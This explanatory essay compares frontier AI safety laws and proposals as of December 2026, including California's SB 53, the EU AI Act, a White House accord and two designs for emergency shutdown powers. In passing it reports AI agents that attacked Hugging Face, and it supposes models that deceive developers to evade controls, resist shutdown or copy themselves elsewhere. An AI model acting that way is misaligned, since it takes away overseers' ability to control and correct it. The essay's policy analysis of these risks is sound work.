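California had a law on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most frontier AI laws have a similar gap. They require companies to describe how they handle dangerous models and penalise those that don't, but few let anyone stop a dangerous model before it does harm.

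### How SB 53 works

Wiener's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a model helped criminals steal $100 from each of ten million people in separate frauds, the losses would total $1 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

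In California, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it protects its model weights. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The Legislature's bill setting these requirements exempts the summaries from public records requests.

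The law does not specify how safe a model must be, so a company can comply more easily by promising less in its framework. This rewards the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in company policies.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the July attack injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The July attack arguably fits that category, but the deception would also have to have revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

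Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The attorney general cannot use the law to keep a model off the market.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends this modest approach. It argues that governments risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 eases this dilemma by requiring companies, which have most of the expertise, to produce evidence that officials can use to write better rules.

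This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but the evidence prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. The Carnegie writers do not think SB 53 is enough, and want California to develop better evaluators, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. But independent expertise is scarce. One of the writers now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives the incident reports.

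### Who can stop a model

This table compares the main rules and two proposals as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Before or after harm? | Who decides? | Burden of proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53**, in force | Developing a very large model, or a critical incident | Disclosure before; penalties after a breach | The company | The state must prove a breach | Up to $1 million per violation |
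| **California SB 813**, signed in September 2026 | A developer seeks an outside assessment | Before | A verifier assesses; the company decides | Nobody has to prove safety | None for going without an assessment |
| **New York RAISE Act**, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Disclosure before; penalties after a breach | The company | The state must prove a breach | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
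| **Illinois SB 315**, enacted | Similar to SB 53 | Disclosure before; penalties after a breach | The company | The state must prove a breach | Civil penalties |
| **EU AI Act**, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Before; fines after a breach | The European Commission can overrule the company | The company must show it complies; the Commission must justify a restriction | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue; restriction or recall of the model |
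| **White House accord**, signed in September 2026 | The company's signature | Before | The company | Nobody has to prove safety | None in law |
| **California's proposed shutdown power** | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Before | State officials, then a court | The state | Immediate shutdown |
| **Anthropic's draft federal bill** | Imminent risk above a stated number of casualties or amount of damage | Before | A federal judge | The Commerce Department | Court order halting the model |

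Of the rules already adopted, only the EU's let an official keep a dangerous model off the market. The American states rely on disclosure beforehand and penalties afterwards. Disclosure can still prevent some harm, because a company that has published its safeguards will find it harder to drop them quietly, and outsiders can point out weak ones. But a company willing to pay the penalty or accept the criticism can still release a dangerous model.

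Legislatures in two states had passed stricter bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the danger of their use. New York's legislature included a similar ban on release in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. The amended act is close to SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

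California has begun to address the shortage of outside checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations, or verifiers, to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verifiers, so California may have few of them for most of 2027, even for developers that want one.

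### Europe's power over its market

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

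The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it considers this necessary, it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even if nobody has been hurt. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing, 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

This power is preventive, but it is weaker than a licence because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. Officials have to find the danger and act on it themselves. The power is also limited to the European market. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training it in California, and the law largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not have stopped the July attack. It also could not recall model weights that people had already downloaded.

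The EU may still influence what happens before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the AI Act and calls for risk assessments during development as well. Companies that want to sell to the EU's 450 million people have a reason to do those assessments properly. The Commission has had its strongest power for only four months, so nobody knows yet how willing it is to use it.

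### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and leading companies had released. This commitment may be the accord's detailed text or a companion to it. It is also voluntary, so its legal effect is the same. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions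 about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Self-regulation has advantages. Companies can revise a voluntary standard within weeks, and they understand their models better than officials do. A public promise also has some legal weight under consumer law, which is the premise of California's suit against OpenAI. But companies can withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and no official could use the accord to stop a model.

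In June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Such an order can stop a model, but without a published standard, other developers cannot tell how safe their own models have to be.

### Two designs for an emergency stop

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes an emergency power to halt AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then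 ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger itself. A shutdown could mean halting a training run, disabling agents or restricting access, with help from the companies that rent out computers.

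Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October, would require a judge's approval to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek that approval, from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that a catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage figures as in SB 53, was foreseeable and close. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

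California's design is faster than Anthropic's, which would give an outside evaluator who found an imminent risk up to 72 hours to report it. The whole attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. After the report, the department would still have to prepare its case. Judges can hear urgent requests within hours, so a shorter reporting deadline might save more time than removing the judge.

Neither power would have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after it ended. Officials could hardly have acted in time in September either, when a training run allegedly continued for two hours after staff saw the alert. For fast failures, a company's ability to shut down its own systems matters more than the government's ability to do so, which is mainly useful when the company refuses.

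Acting first also causes more mistaken shutdowns. If a judge would always reach the right answer, officials should act without waiting for one when:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the extra harm from waiting for the judge, and *C* is the cost of a mistaken shutdown until a court lifts it. Suppose a mistaken shutdown would cost $1 billion. If waiting would add $20 billion of harm in a real emergency, officials should act without waiting whenever *q* is above about 5% (1 ÷ 21). If waiting would add only $100 million, *q* must exceed about 91% (1 ÷ 1.1). An immediate order therefore makes sense when the danger is growing by the hour, but seldom when it will be much the same next week.

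The formula depends on officials being honest, and Anthropic has reason to doubt that they always will be. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before the forced suspension. An official who could switch off a model without a judge's approval could use that power to punish a company for criticising the government. The company might later win in court, but its customers could have left by then.

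To prevent this, Anthropic's draft bill would allow only one department and one court to act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would bar every other federal agency from independently halting a model's development, release or internal use. This would prevent a repeat of the June suspension, but it would leave the government with no alternative if the Commerce Department failed to act.

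The draft's narrow trigger also limits what the court could prevent. An agent that had taken over hospital computers would probably meet it, but a model that looked dangerous only in laboratory tests might not. The department would have to show that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage were both foreseeable and near. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has done that much damage, but officials would not have to wait for such damage because the test concerns future risk. California's trigger, a serious risk of losing control, covers more of the potentially irreversible failures but gives officials more room for error and abuse.

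A compromise would let officials halt a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. This would keep most of California's speed, but the government, not the company, would have to go to court if it wanted to keep the model off for longer.

California's report calls full shutdown a last resort and acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. This limit applies to both designs, so any government relying on a kill switch also needs rules to stop people from stealing the weights.

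### The rest of California's report

The shutdown power is for emergencies, and most of the report concerns the ordinary supervision that might prevent them. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that every large developer would have to meet both during training and after release. This would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which lets each company write its own standard.

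Licensed verifiers would check whether developers met these standards and send the state their unredacted findings. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would bear the burden of proof. If a company could not prove compliance, a court could forbid further development of a model until it did. That would give California something close to a licensing system, though only after a dispute reached a judge.

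Verifiers have a reason to be lenient with the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The report therefore suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies, and that the state be able to revoke the licences of verifiers that lose their independence or expertise. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators that want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

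Developers would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The state would then hear about events like the July attack, and could collect reports of near misses from every developer, as NASA does from pilots. But California would have to give developers some of the protection from penalties that pilots get, which might be hard to reconcile with suing developers.

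Each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models. Verifiers would look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying itself to another server, or an outsider gaining access to the controls. The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

The most unusual proposal addresses recursive self-improvement by requiring companies to report each quarter how they divided their computing power between different kinds of work, including AI research done by AI systems. Officials could limit the share used for that research if they judged the risk unacceptable.

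A limit on the share of computing power used for automated research is easier to check than a limit on intelligence, because companies already measure computing power. But the amount allowed would grow with the company. If a company tripled its computing power, a 20% limit would allow as much automated research as 60% of its earlier total. Officials would have to keep lowering the percentage or set a fixed amount. Wiblin warns that companies might also relabel AI research, so how the rule defines it would matter as much as the percentage.

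The report covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. Its authors expect trained auditors to make it easier to test for those harms later, according to CalMatters.

### Objections to California's plan

Wiblin expects companies to challenge a Californian law on three grounds: free speech, due process and the state's reach beyond its borders.

The US First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, so a company might argue that compulsory safety reports violate it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is considering a similar argument from xAI against a Californian law on disclosing training data. On 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026),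 in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But in 2024 the same court ruled against a Californian law that made social media companies explain their policies on hate speech and other disputed subjects. Requirements to report test results and incidents are therefore probably safer from legal challenge than requirements to report a company's opinions. Shutdown orders are harder to assess, because courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as protected speech.

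Due process normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property or stops its business. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies if a hearing follows soon after. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close surface mines that put the public in imminent danger. California's proposed order resembles those mine closure orders, since it requires imminent danger and lets the company go to court. It would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if officials used it for a slow or speculative risk, because they would have had time to hold a hearing first.

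A Californian order could also switch off a model for customers in Texas or France. Companies could argue that one state should not control business elsewhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. A law on companies that operate in California also has a good chance of surviving, but stopping a service everywhere goes further than setting conditions for sales within the state. Officials could reduce the legal risk by basing an order on a company's activities in California, where much frontier training and testing happens.

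A broader objection is that the plan would concentrate power. The same state would write the standards, license the verifiers, limit research and switch off models, so a governor could put pressure on a company at several points. Supporters can fairly reply that someone already holds this power, since a few executives now make these decisions without any say from voters or judges, but that does not make it safe for the government to use it. The requirement for compelling evidence and the company's right to go to court would help, as would having different offices write the standards and order shutdowns.

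Strict rules could also concentrate the market if only the largest companies could afford to comply. SB 53 avoids much of this by applying its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic's framework would likewise cover only the largest developers. But an exemption based on revenue could leave a small company with a very dangerous model uncovered, and this becomes more likely as training gets cheaper.

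Technology companies also complain that different state laws are expensive to follow. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, including some of California's. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong enough. Vanguard quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

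### When any of this could become law

From 7 December 2026, legislators can introduce bills based on California's report. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He also welcomed common standards and independent verification, but Wiblin notes that he did not mention the limit on recursive self-improvement.

A law that California passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027, in which case the law would come too late. His forecast is disputed. California has two ways to move faster. The legislature could pass an urgent law, which takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, though some of them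 might ask for weaker rules in return for their votes. Or the governor could call a special session, in which a simple majority is enough but the law takes effect about three months after the session ends.

Binding rules face a higher barrier in Congress because Trump opposes them, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the November elections. Even with every Democrat's vote, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that many, and some Republican senators have already pushed for action on AI. Wiener won a House seat in the same elections and has promised to introduce an AI safety bill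 there.
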